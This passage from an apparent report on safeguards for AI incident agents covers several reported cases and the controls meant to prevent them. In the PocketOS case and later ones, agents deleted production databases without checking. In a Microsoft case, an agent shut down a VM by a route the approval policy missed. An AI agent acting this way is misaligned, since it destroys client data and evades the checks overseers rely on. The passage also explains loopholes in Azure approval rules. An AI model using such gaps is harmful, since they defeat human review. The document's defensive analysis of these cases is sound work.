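In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account, which agrees with Crane's about the command but not about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token has unlimited power. Abdelwahab says that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace or project, though he admits that this option was not obvious to someone creating a token. He also discloses that anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, which Crane had not mentioned. A deletion command sent by a program, as the agent's was, took effect at once. Railway has since added the 48-hour window for those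 commands too.

The data survived because Railway, the hosting company, also keeps disaster backups at another site. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable on Crane's screen. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, says his team restored the data within 30 minutes of getting in touch with Crane, who confirmed the recovery on Sunday (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Crane had posted messages to Cooper and a colleague within ten minutes of the deletion, and more than 30 hours later still had no answer about recovery. The repair was quick, so most of the disruption seems to have come from slow escalation at Railway.

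Nobody could have stepped in during those nine seconds, so only safeguards already in place could have stopped the deletion. Crane could have kept the token out of the agent's reach, Cursor could have blocked the command, and Railway could have delayed it. The event fits both Crane's account, which mainly blames Cursor and Railway, and Cooper's, which blames a "rogue customer AI" with a token that had full permissions.

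When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This is plausible, but a model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what happened inside the model. The agent also wrote that it had broken a rule against destructive commands. The rule it quoted covers commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, but not the deletion of disks, so an agent could have obeyed it and still deleted the database.

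### Later losses and a disputed one

In July 2026, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, had similarly mistaken a live environment for a test one and destroyed a developer's database. Backups restored only part of the data.

In October an agent with access to a Swedish reality show's production server reportedly deleted the finished season weeks before its release. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, months of work were lost, and the season needs editing again because the backup had also failed. Both stories are press reports, which are weaker evidence than the detailed accounts that the customer and host each published in the PocketOS case. If they are accurate, recovery depended on having a working copy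 that the agent could not reach.

Railway's own AI assistant diagnoses failed deployments and manages services for customers. In *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one* (siriuswitje, 2026), a customer complained that the assistant had attached an empty volume to a database during recovery from a Railway outage on 19 May, and that the original volume, with 433 megabytes of data, was missing. About a week later, Railway's staff replied that the data was still on the volume and that the outage had corrupted the database's transaction log.

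The staff did not say whether the assistant had also attached an empty volume. The repair they suggested failed because it had to run under a different user account. The best available explanation is that an ordinary outage caused the damage, although the customer's first post could easily be mistaken for a case of an agent destroying data.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Conventional automation caused a far larger failure two months before the Kiro outage. On 19 October 2025, a fault in AWS's Northern Virginia region disrupted services such as Snapchat and Venmo. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to the programs that maintain the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on.

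Other programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the directory that turns names into network addresses. A program called the DNS Planner regularly writes a new plan for which addresses to list. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that updates continue if one copy fails.

That night, one Enactor was unusually slow. Before starting, it had checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, which was true at the time. While it worked, a faster Enactor applied a much newer plan. The slow Enactor then overwrote the new plan for DynamoDB's main address in the region with its old one. The faster Enactor, having finished, ran a clean-up that deleted very old plans, including the one now in use. The address no longer pointed to any servers, and none of the Enactors could repair the record.

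Each Enactor followed its instructions, and its check would have worked if nothing had changed before it acted. An incident agent that confirms a diagnosis and acts ten minutes later can fail in the same way. The AI repair agent STRATUS depends on only one program changing a system at a time, which was not the case here.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB's address record becomes empty |
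| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers identify the DNS fault |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers finish restoring the record, but new virtual machines still fail to start |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting the servers that manage launches |
| 5:28 a.m. | Launches start to succeed, but network settings arrive late |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off automatic failover for load balancers |
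| 1:50 p.m. | Virtual machine launches return to normal |
| 2:20 p.m. | The event ends |

The DNS fault lasted a little over two and a half hours, but the whole event lasted more than 14. The program that manages AWS's physical servers holds leases on them, which are temporary records of control that it has to keep renewing. It lost these leases while DynamoDB was unreachable. When DynamoDB came back, so many leases needed renewing that attempts timed out and rejoined the queue, and the program stopped making progress. AWS had no written procedure for this, so engineers had to work one out.

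Later, load balancer health checks began to fail on new machines whose network settings had not yet arrived. In response, automatic failover took working capacity out of service until engineers turned the failover off. AWS also disabled the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the fault.

The October outage supports Amazon's argument that software can do great harm without AI. But Amazon's engineers could trace the fault to a particular sequence of events and fix it. An agent that deleted an environment on one run may act differently on the next, so a company cannot rely on correcting the behavior and has to restrict what the agent can do.

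### The outages of November 2026

AI drew suspicion again in November 2026, when failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the National Security Agency within about a week. *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Homeland Security secretary Markwayne Mullin blaming superintelligence: "I believe that it's the SI."

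Nobody has shown that AI agents caused these outages. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) gives more ordinary explanations. Microsoft attributed nearly a day without email to two software bugs, one of which had gone unnoticed for three months. The FAA's problem came from a router in Arkansas, and airlines cancelled more than 12,000 flights. The Trump administration saw "zero" indication that the outages were linked or caused by attackers, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

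AI may have contributed to outages indirectly. Models have found thousands of security flaws in recent months, and companies are rushing to patch them. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some of those patches caused failures. In that case, the remedy would be to test patches more carefully, as restricting agents would not help.

### What case reports can establish

One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure can happen. Cooper first said the PocketOS deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible", and Railway changed its system within days. The company could see that immediate, irreversible deletion was a bad idea without knowing how often agents delete databases.

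Reported cases cannot show how often agents fail, because nobody counts the changes they make without causing damage. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. If agents made 10 million changes over the same period, that would be about one case per 53,000 changes, but if they made a billion, it would be one per 5.3 million. The true number is probably higher than 188, since companies have little reason to publicise their mistakes. Cyera sells security software for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the count.

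Publicity also distorts the sample. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, while a database that an engineer deletes by hand rarely makes the news. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, notes that Amazon published two rebuttals in three weeks over outages linked to AI, and cannot recall it doing so for a routine outage. Such disputes bring even more coverage to the AI cases.

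Several reports of one event may also rest on the same evidence. The Decoder, Engadget, TechRadar and The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, all drew on the Financial Times in reporting the Kiro outage. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, includes a blog post about the outage, *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026). The post states as fact that Kiro acted without asking permission, which Amazon has never confirmed, and calls Kiro an internal tool, although Amazon sells subscriptions to it. The database is useful for finding cases, but adding up its entries would not give a failure rate.

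Reports of outages attributed to agents don't include the errors that agents prevent. Suppose agents make 10,000 changes in a year and cause two outages, while engineers making the same changes would have caused five. The news would cover the two outages, but nobody could identify the three that the agents avoided. Microsoft could measure the interruptions that Narya prevented only because it compared randomly assigned servers.

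A managed service provider can at least count all the changes its own agents make, including those that cause no problems. It would need many changes without an outage to show that its agents rarely cause them. If an agent caused an outage once in every 1,000 changes on average, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 3,000.

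## Permissions, approvals and rollback

PocketOS lost its live database in nine seconds, so a company that lets agents change live systems needs most of its safeguards in place beforehand.

Suppose the payment service runs on 20 machines, all on release 42, which has the leak. An agent has found the leak and proposes rolling the service back to release 41. At Google, this request would go through Actus, a gateway between the agents that investigate incidents and the tools that change live systems. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe Actus in enough detail to trace the rollback through it.

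### From request to plan

The agent needs its own identity. Google does not let agents use the standing credentials of the engineers who build them, because one bad prompt to an agent with that access could bring down Google's services worldwide. If an agent has a separate identity, other systems can refuse it anything reserved for humans, and the logs record which agent made each change. In the Kiro outage, the tool reportedly had the same permissions as the engineer using it. AWS previewed identities for individual agents in December 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026).

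The agent's identity should have only the permissions its task requires, a principle called least privilege. Here the agent has to read the payment service's telemetry and release records and request a rollback of that one service. It doesn't need permission to change the order database, and without it the agent can't delete the orders, even if it makes a wrong diagnosis or follows a malicious instruction hidden in a log. But least privilege only works if people know what each permission allows, and PocketOS's founder did not know this.

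The agent chooses from a list of repairs in Actus, such as draining traffic or adding capacity, but doesn't run rollbacks itself. Actus turns the choice into a concrete plan, so "roll back payments" becomes "replace release 42 with release 41 on these 20 machines". This precision matters at a company that makes many releases a day, because "the previous release" may have changed by the time the repair starts.

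### Checks before the change

A dry run predicts what an action would do, and how much it would affect, without changing anything. Google requires every tool its agents use to support dry runs. For the payment service, a dry run could show that release 41 is no longer in storage, or that the plan also covers machines belonging to another service. It would probably not show how release 41 handles data written by release 42. If release 42 changed the format of stored orders, release 41 may be unable to read them.

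Actus also checks that the action relates to an open incident and looks for other actions under way that could conflict with it. STRATUS has to assume there are none. Actus can only check for changes that go through it, so it may miss an engineer's manual edits.

The plan must also be safe to carry out now, so Google's risk assessment takes into account releases in progress, other incidents, the time of day, and how much more downtime the service's target allows. Draining traffic from one site, for example, may be harmless on a quiet night but dangerous at a regional peak, when the other sites have little spare capacity.

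The payment rollback takes two machines out of service at a time, which leaves 18. If the service needs 12 machines at 3 a.m. and 19 on a Friday evening, the rollback is safe at night but causes timeouts on Friday evening. Suppose the agent has permission to roll back this service without approval. At night, Actus lets it proceed. On Friday evening, Actus finds a higher risk and sends the request to an engineer for approval. It does the same if the live system looks abnormal.

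During a large outage, risk rises for many services at once, so the gateway would send engineers the most approval requests when they have the least time. Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not discuss this drawback, and they do not report how often Actus switches to requiring approval or how long the requests then wait. A managed service provider copying the design should estimate how many requests would arrive in its worst hour and whether its on-call engineers could handle them.

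### Approval and a limited rollout

The engineer should see the exact plan, the dry run's result and the reason the gateway requires approval. The approval should cover only that plan and expire after a few minutes, because conditions can change between a check and an action, as they did in AWS's October 2025 outage.

Even an approved change should start small. AWS's *OPS06-BP01 Plan for unsuccessful changes* recommends smaller changes because they do less harm and take less time to recover from. In the payment case, the agent could roll back two of the 20 machines and watch them for 20 minutes before rolling back the rest.

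The agent has to watch memory use rather than response times. Installing release 41 also restarts the program and empties its memory, so response times on those two machines will improve even if the diagnosis is wrong. A better test is to restart another two machines without changing their release, then compare memory use across both pairs. A leak that fills the memory in six hours would use about 6% of it in 20 minutes. If memory use climbs on the machines that were only restarted and stays flat on the ones with release 41, the unchanged release is very probably the cause.

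### Verified recovery, undo and the emergency stop

Once the rollback starts, Actus keeps checking whether it has succeeded or failed. A rollback can complete without fixing the problem, so someone should confirm that response times and queues are normal, then check memory again after six hours, when any remaining leak would cause trouble again.

If errors rise on the first two machines, the agent should restore release 42. The plan should define the limit, for example twice the error rate of the other machines for five minutes. The engineer can then approve the repair and its reversal together, so the agent doesn't have to wait for a second approval while customers see errors.

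Google's engineers also have a "Red Button" that can pause all agent actions in progress, block new ones, or withdraw autonomous authority from every agent. The last option is the mildest, since agents can still prepare repairs for humans to approve. Pausing is not always safe. An engineer who stops the payment rollback after seven machines leaves two releases running, which may be worse than either alone if they store orders differently. Each plan should therefore identify safe stopping points. Google also requires limits on how fast agents can act, and automatic cut-offs for agents caught in a loop, which work even when no human is watching.

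### Azure SRE Agent and AWS DevOps Agent

Microsoft and Amazon sell incident agents that share many safeguards but differ in how much they are allowed to change without approval. According to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, Azure SRE Agent has two main settings. In Review mode, it proposes a change to Azure infrastructure and waits for an administrator to approve it, while in Autonomous mode it makes the change and reports afterwards.

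Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents, but new incident response plans start in Autonomous mode. In an older version of Microsoft's guide *Run modes*, new plans started in Review, and a global setting capped the authority of every plan. A provider that learned the old defaults could easily give a new plan more authority than it intended. Even in Review mode, the agent needs approval only for infrastructure actions. It can send emails and post messages without approval, so it could tell a client about a data loss that never happened.

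Administrators can add rules that allow a tool, deny it, or make the agent ask for approval. According to Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, deny rules override allow rules, which override ask rules. In Autonomous mode, Azure automatically approves requests under an ask rule, so no human sees them. Any user can also add an allow rule for a single conversation, which skips approval even in Review mode. Read literally, this means that someone who cannot approve a restart could exempt restarts from approval. Administrators can also write hooks, programs that check each tool call in context. A hook can require human approval in either mode, but it can also override a deny rule.

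Permissions are a firmer safeguard. Microsoft's *Run modes*, a later version of the guide, says that an agent without permission for a change must request temporary access, even in Autonomous mode. If an administrator agrees, Microsoft says, the agent uses the administrator's permissions for one operation and then returns to its own identity. The simplest way to keep humans in charge of changes on Azure may therefore be to give the agent's own identity read-only access.

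AWS DevOps Agent, now called AWS Ops Agent, needs approval for every change to a customer's AWS resources. AWS's *What's new* states that such changes are off by default and that logs record who gave each approval. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, quotes AWS's guide on how permissions work. The customer creates a role that sets the upper limit on the agent's permissions. When an operator approves a change, AWS issues temporary credentials that cover only that operation and the resources involved. AWS refuses deletions even if the operator approves them, because it wants people to perform them with their own credentials.

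Takayama tried the feature on a demonstration system with two faults. When a network route was faulty, the agent asked for approval and added the route, and the application recovered. When a missing firewall rule cut off a database, the agent proposed a repair but could not carry it out because the operation was not on AWS's list of supported actions. A fixed list makes the agent more predictable but excludes some useful repairs.

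| | Azure SRE Agent | AWS DevOps Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure changes without approval | Possible in Autonomous mode | No |
| Default | Autonomous for new incident response plans | Changes switched off |
| Range of actions | Anything in Azure's command line, within its permissions | AWS's list of supported actions, within the customer's role |
| Deletions | Customers can block them with a deny rule | Refused even with approval |
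| Permissions for a change | Agent's own, or an administrator's for one operation | Temporary, for the approved operation only |

Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* describes the range of Azure's actions. AWS has also added mitigation plans that an operator runs one stage at a time and can stop or roll back (AWS, *Document history*, 2 December 2026). Running in stages suits the payment repair, which should pause after the first two machines.

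### Sorting actions by reversibility and reach

GitLab's *Agent tool governance* sorts agents' tools into those that read, write or delete. In an undated post, Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent team describes a similar boundary, under which the agent reads freely, waits for approval before it changes anything, and cannot delete. The team considers this safe but too crude, because it treats every change alike, whether it restarts one machine or moves the main database.

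A provider can separate them by how easily someone could undo the action and how much it could affect. The assignments below are a reasonable starting point for the payment service.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Reach | Degree of authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query memory use or release records | Nothing to undo | Little, if the query is small | Read-only investigation |
| Restart one of 20 machines | Not strictly, but the machine returns to work | One machine | Bounded autonomous action |
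| Roll back two machines | Yes, if both releases can read the data | A tenth of the service | Bounded autonomous action |
| Roll back all 20 machines | Yes, on the same condition | Whole service | Action with approval at first |
| Open a firewall port | The setting, but not any data exposure | Possibly the whole client | Action with approval |
| Fail over the database | Only partly, once new orders arrive | Every service that uses it | Action with approval from a senior engineer |
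| Delete a database or its backups | No | Every service that uses it | Advice only; a human does it |

Permissions should be set for each action rather than for the agent as a whole. The same agent can restart a machine on its own, roll back a service with approval, and recommend a deletion but not carry it out. The permission an action needs can also change. For example, if release 42 converts all stored orders to a new format, a rollback may corrupt data, even if it was easy to undo before the release.

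Actions near the top of the table can still do harm. A heavy query can slow a struggling database, and a restart clears the memory that would have shown which objects were leaking. Zhao and colleagues point out that operational actions change the evidence available for later decisions. The agent should save a copy of one machine's memory before restarting that machine.

### Why a confidence score is a poor gate

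An agent's confidence alone shouldn't decide whether it can make a change, although a fixed threshold of 95% would be simpler. A wrong restart and a wrong failover do very different amounts of harm, and agents' confidence is often badly calibrated. The score may also measure confidence in the diagnosis rather than in the fix. Suppose an agent is rightly 97% sure that release 42 causes the leak, but release 41 has only a 90% chance of running properly on the current data. The rollback then has about an 87% chance of working.

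A confidence score also doesn't measure whether the agent did the necessary checks. Microsoft's team describes an agent required to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. Once, it lost access to the logging service before it had finished the last two. The agent matched the situation to a remembered case in which a shutdown had been safe, and shut the machine down by a route that the approval policy did not cover. An agent with a high confidence score could do the same. A rule requiring recent results from all five checks would have blocked the shutdown, provided that every route to a shutdown enforced it.

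Microsoft's team now wants a guard outside the agent's own reasoning to check each action for what it does, what it affects, and whether the evidence is current and confirmed. Low-risk actions with good evidence would proceed, and the rest would wait for a human. The guard can still take the agent's confidence into account, but it should be able to stop an action however confident the agent is. The team is still building this and calls it the least settled part of its design.

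### What an escalation should contain

When the gateway requires approval on Friday evening, the engineer may be at dinner and know nothing about the incident. The approval request has to contain enough information for the engineer to decide without repeating the investigation.

| Part | In the payment incident, at 18:30 |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Memory has climbed on all 20 machines since release 42 went live at 12:30, with links to the graphs |
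| Rejected explanations | Customer surge: users are sending a normal number of requests. Database fault: queries take as long as usual |
| Missing evidence | No machine still runs release 41, so a direct comparison is impossible |
| Actions already taken | No changes; the dry run of the rollback succeeded |
| Decision needed | Roll back now, with slower checkouts, or restart machines one at a time and roll back after the peak |
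| Deadline | 19:00, because either repair takes about 40 minutes and memory will run out at about 19:40 |

Listing the rejected explanations lets an engineer spot a bad argument quickly. If the agent had ruled out a surge by counting all requests instead of only those from users, someone who knows about the checkout retries could see the mistake. Listing the missing evidence is just as useful, because a report that leaves it out, as one did in the ARGUS study, looks more complete than it is. The message should stay short and link to the full investigation.

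The deadline is calculated backwards from when the damage would occur, because an engineer who sees only "urgent" cannot tell whether there is time to find a laptop or call a colleague.

Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, propose a common format for records of work shared between humans and agents. Each record includes who assigned the task, what evidence the agent used, how a human changed its output and why, and the outcome. The format also distinguishes a deliberate decision to escalate from silence, a timeout or a failure. This is useful at night, when an agent that is waiting for an answer and one that has crashed can look the same on a dashboard. CHAP is still a draft, and so far it is supported by an argument about what such records need, not by a trial showing that it improves handovers.

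### When nobody answers

An agent should never treat an engineer's silence as approval, because the engineer may be asleep or without a signal. The agent also cannot treat silence as a final refusal while the service is failing, so the company should decide in advance whom to call next and what the agent may do in the meantime.

In the payment incident, the agent could call the secondary engineer after five minutes and a manager after 15. If nobody has answered by 19:00, it can restart the machines one at a time, a fallback that engineers approved months earlier. This leaves 19 in service, just enough for the peak, and should give engineers about six more hours. The agent keeps calling because restarting doesn't fix the leak.

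Some decisions have no safe fallback when nobody answers a request for approval. Suppose an agent is 95% likely to be right about a database failover, a wrong failover costs $50,000, and the outage costs $20 a minute. Failing over without approval costs $2,500 on average, as much as 125 minutes of outage, so waiting is cheaper for about the first two hours. A provider whose engineers regularly take longer than that to answer needs more people on call rather than an agent that can act without approval.

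An approval may also arrive after the system has changed. If the engineer approves the 18:30 rollback plan at 20:15, someone may have deployed release 43 in the meantime. The agent should repeat the dry run and the risk check before the gateway runs the plan, and ask again if anything important has changed.

### Measured effects and engineering judgement

Researchers have measured only some of these safeguards. In the approval experiments, people missed many bad requests, while Anthropic's automated check caught most dangerous commands. Limiting repairs according to their reach and reversibility modestly reduced harmful ones in a test application, and STRATUS's developers tested undo on benchmarks. None of this evidence comes from a controlled trial of language-model agents repairing live services.

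Separate identities, dry runs, handover formats and emergency stops are based mostly on engineering judgement. Google has not published how many harmful repairs Actus has blocked or let through, or how many sound repairs it has delayed. Microsoft and AWS document what their settings do, but not how often they prevent damage.

Some safeguards need less measurement than others. An agent without permission to delete a database cannot delete it, whichever model it runs on. Confirming this doesn't require a trial, but someone has to check that the permissions are as narrow as they look. The value of a dry run, however, depends on how often its predictions are right, which has to be measured.

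AWS is trying to extend this certainty to more complicated rules. Its Greenlight service, in preview since 1 December 2026, lets customers define rules for their agents and uses mathematical proof to verify that the agents will stay within them (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*). It also looks for gaps and conflicts, including combinations of access that would allow an unintended action (Millward, 2026, *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*). A proof might establish that an agent never rolls back payments during another release, but not that release 42 caused the leak or that the customer chose sensible rules.

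### How many successes justify removing approval

Google requires "sustained, statistically significant success rates" before an agent can act without approval, but does not publish a number. A provider can work one out. If a repair fails with probability p, the chance that n independent repairs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of such a perfect record satisfies

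(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, this gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. To show that the rate is below 1%, a provider needs about 300 repairs without a failure, and to show that it is below 0.1%, about 3,000. One failure raises the requirement for 1% to about 475 repairs, and two raise it to about 630.

The rate to aim for depends on the costs. By the threshold rule, an agent should act alone only if its failure rate is below H ÷ E, the cost of a call divided by the cost of an error. Combining this with the upper bound gives

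n ≈ 3 × E ÷ H

| Repair | Cost if wrong | Highest acceptable failure rate | Successes needed | Time at 20 repairs a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | $500 | 10% | 30 | 6 weeks |
| Rollback | $5,000 | 1% | 300 | 15 months |
| Database failover | $50,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 | 12.5 years |

The table assumes a call costs $50 and the engineer is always right, which makes approval look better than it is. If making customers wait adds $300 to the cost of each call, the rollback needs only about 43 successes.

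Better safeguards can also reduce the amount of evidence needed. If a trial on two of the 20 machines reliably catches a bad rollback, the error costs perhaps $500 instead of $5,000, and 30 successes are enough. This is a good reason to invest in limited rollouts and quick undo before trying to collect thousands of trials. A partial trial does not help with a failover, because it is harder to move only a tenth of the database's work first.

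Microsoft advises customers to keep its agent in Review mode for two to four weeks, then give it autonomy over the kinds of action they always approve. A team that approves five restarts a week would have 10 to 20 cases by then. Even if every restart worked, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 26% after 10 cases and 14% after 20. That may be enough to justify autonomy on a test machine, but it is little evidence for letting the agent roll back production systems on its own.

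A repair should count as a success only if the service recovered, the fault did not return, and nothing else broke. Approvals should not be counted as successes, because engineers with automation bias approve bad repairs too. Errors in the records matter more as the target gets stricter. If 2% of recorded successes were really failures that nobody noticed, a perfect record of 300 repairs would include about six failures. Google checks a varied sample of its automatically labelled incidents by hand for a similar reason.

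The trials must also be independent. Forty restarts during one outage are closer to one trial than to 40, because they probably all succeed or fail for the same reason. Pooling clients causes a similar problem. An agent with 300 successes across 40 clients may have made only five repairs for one client, and five successes are compatible with a 45% failure rate on that client's system.

A provider should measure how often whole repairs fail, not just individual steps. When introducing Greenlight, Amazon's cloud chief, Matt Garman, said that a 0.1% error rate over 1,000 loops leaves a success rate of about 35% (Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*). The exact figure is 36.8% if errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task. Many of an incident agent's errors are harmless, such as a query that fails and runs again. But if a repair consists of five changes,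 each with a 1% chance of serious failure, the whole repair fails 4.9% of the time by the same calculation.

### Restarting the count and withdrawing authority

The calculation assumes that the failure rate stays the same. A new model may diagnose faults better on average and still make a mistake that the old one never made, so 300 successes with the old model are weak evidence about rare failures of the new one. The failure rate can also change when the agent's instructions, memory or tools change, or when the client's system does, for example if a new database makes rollbacks harder.

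A provider can keep some of its evidence after a system change if it tracks whether the agent chose the right repair separately from whether the repair tool, such as a rollback tool, worked as intended. When the model is replaced, the provider restarts the count of the agent's choices, but the tool's record still applies. A new database means restarting the tool's count and probably the count of choices too, because the agent now faces different faults. Replaying old incidents with a new model can also expose obvious problems before it goes live.

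Frequent model updates limit how much a small provider can learn about an agent's reliability. With 20 rollbacks a month and a new model every three months, the provider never has more than 60 trials of the same agent. Even if all 60 succeed, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 5%. If a repair must fail less than 1% of the time, the provider should keep the approval step, delay model updates, or reduce the damage a wrong repair can do.

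An agent should lose authority more easily than it gains it. After a single failure, the provider can immediately require human approval again, for that kind of repair only, while engineers find out what happened. Requiring approval for 20 rollbacks a month costs only about $1,000 in calls, less than one wrong rollback. A single failure does not prove that the agent has become worse, since an agent with a true failure rate of 1% has a 39% chance of failing at least once in its next 50 repairs. If engineers change the agent to fix the problem, its count starts again. Authority should also lapse when an agent has not made a particular repair for several months, since the system it learned on may have changed.

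## What clients and providers owe each other, in contract and law

Google, Microsoft and Amazon mostly run incident agents on their own systems. If one of those agents causes an outage through a bad change, the company that set its permissions also pays for the outage. A managed service provider runs its agent on a client's system, so the client bears much of the harm from decisions made by the provider's software or staff. Amazon and a newspaper's sources disagreed over who was at fault for the Kiro outage, even though Amazon owned the agent and the cloud and employed the engineer. A similar disagreement between a provider and its client can determine which company pays for the damage.

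### Split knowledge and authority

Suppose a provider's agent proposes failing over a client's order database at 3 a.m. to a standby copy that lacks the last four minutes of orders. The provider's engineer can judge whether the standby copy will work, but only the client knows whether it can rebuild those orders from payment records or whether a payroll run starts at four. The orders also belong to the client, so the client should decide whether to risk losing them. A third company may hold something both need, as Railway did when it had the only recent backup of PocketOS's data.

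When a client's database needs a failover, an agent that escalates to the engineer who knows the database may reach someone with no right to approve it. The client's duty manager has that right but may not understand the evidence. The agent should call both at once, and tell the engineer about the technical risk and the manager about the lost orders.

Providers that sell agents do not always explain this division. *Agents + Experts*, from Caylent, which manages systems on Amazon's cloud, describes agents that carry out known repairs within pre-approved bounds and hand over when their confidence is too low. Caylent's experts set the bounds and are accountable, because "agents cannot be held accountable". At one client, ExecOnline, the client's engineers also help govern the agents. But the article gives no contract terms, and accountability within Caylent is different from a promise to compensate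 a client.

Caylent also warns that an agent's permissions can grow when it reaches the limit of its access and requests more, and a well-meaning engineer grants it full control of a storage service to keep the work moving. If that engineer works for the provider and the storage belongs to the client, the client may never learn that its risk has changed.

### How uptime promises change the decision

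A promise of 99.9% uptime allows 43.2 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. A 15-minute wait for approval uses about a third of that. If the agent calls the provider's engineer, who then calls the client, and each takes 15 minutes to answer, the two waits use 69% of the month's allowance.

Penalties can make the provider act too soon. Suppose the client's service has been down for 30 minutes this month, and the provider owes a $1,000 credit if the total passes 43.2 minutes. The agent proposes a database failover that would end the outage at once if it worked. Waiting 15 minutes for the client to respond would trigger the credit. A wrong failover would cost the client $50,000, but the contract limits the provider's total liability to $10,000. The outage costs the client $20 a minute, and a call costs $50 of an engineer's time.

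| | Provider and client together | Provider alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of calling a human | $350 | $1,050 |
| Cost of a wrong failover | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Escalation threshold | 0.993 | 0.895 |

The first column omits the credit because it only moves money from one company to the other. If the agent is 95% likely to be right, acting costs the provider $500 on average, about half the cost of calling. For the two companies together, acting costs $2,500 and calling costs $350. A provider that sets the threshold to minimize its own costs would let the agent act when it should call.

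Under the same credit, the provider has no further contractual reason to hurry once downtime passes 43.2 minutes, because it owes $1,000 however long the outage lasts. A credit of $20 per minute of downtime would match the client's loss throughout. If the provider also had to pay the full $50,000 for a wrong failover, its threshold would rise to 0.993, the same as for both companies together. The provider would charge more for such a contract, and a small provider might be unable to take on the risk at any price. A client that accepts a low limit on liability should therefore keep the right to approve any action that could cost much more than the limit.

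The contract also has to settle whether time spent waiting for the client's decision counts against the provider. If the provider asks for approval at 3:00 and the client answers at 3:15, it seems unfair to count those 15 minutes. But if waits never count, the provider can gain time by asking needless questions. One solution is to exclude the wait only when the action is on an agreed list of actions that need approval and the request contained the evidence the client needed.

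Fees per ticket can reward too much escalation. Suppose the client pays $80 for each ticket an engineer handles, and the work costs the provider $50. The provider then earns $30 whenever its agent escalates a restart that the agent could have done safely alone. The provider also profits from leaving recurring faults unfixed. If a memory leak requires an engineer to restart the payment service every night, it brings in about 30 fees a month, and rolling back the faulty release would end that income. A flat monthly fee removes both rewards, but each escalation then costs the provider $50 with no extra revenue, which favours letting the agent act.

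These sums show what the contracts reward but don't measure how often providers act on that incentive. They also leave out a strong reason for care, since a provider that loses a client's orders may also lose the client. A client can still check for the problem by reviewing a sample of escalated and autonomous repairs and tracking how many incidents recur.

### One mistake at many clients

A provider with 40 clients may run the same agent, with the same instructions, for all of them. Suppose someone adds a rule that restarts any server with high memory use, and the rule also matches database servers that use a lot of memory by design. The agent could restart databases at all 40 clients within minutes, whereas an engineer working by hand would probably notice the mistake after the first client complained.

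Separate credentials solve part of this problem. If the agent gets access to one client at a time, for one incident, it cannot change client B's firewall while it investigates client A. Anyone who steals that access can also reach only one client. But separate credentials would not prevent the restarts caused by the faulty memory rule, because the agent would restart each database with the correct credentials for that client.

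Staggered changes limit that kind of mistake. Suppose the provider tries each new rule on one client for a day, then on four more for a day, and then on the remaining 35. If each day's trial has an 80% chance of exposing a bad rule, the rule reaches an average of 3.2 clients:

1 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 35 = 3.2

At $50,000 a client, the average loss falls from $2 million to $160,000. The first client takes on more risk than the others, so the provider should start with its own systems. But staggering an urgent security patch would leave the last 35 clients exposed for two more days.

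A provider can add a limit across all its clients, for instance by pausing a repair that the agent has tried at more than three clients in an hour. Microsoft's Narya has a similar limit for each cluster of servers. The pause will sometimes be wrong, because a real fault at a cloud company can hit many clients at once.

Clients hit by such a fault also share an on-call engineer. Each contract may promise a response within 15 minutes, and the provider can keep that promise on an ordinary night. But if 40 clients escalate at once and the engineer clears four cases an hour, the last client waits about ten hours. Clients should ask how many others share their engineer and who comes first when many need help at the same time.

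The agent's memory is a third link between clients. Caylent advertises agents trained on 12 years of its own operating records, and experience from one client can help another. But a false lesson would spread the same way, and a client may not want competitors to learn the details of its outages. Caylent lists leaks through an agent's memory among the risks that experts must control.

### Reporting duties under NIS2

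The European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022), a cybersecurity law that member states implement through national laws, covers managed service providers by name. It applies to medium-sized and large providers, and to smaller ones in special cases, such as when a company is a country's only supplier of an essential service. A provider outside the EU that serves clients inside it must appoint a representative there. The directive's definition of a managed service provider includes companies that install, manage, operate or maintain IT systems, while the UK bill's definition leaves out one-off installations.

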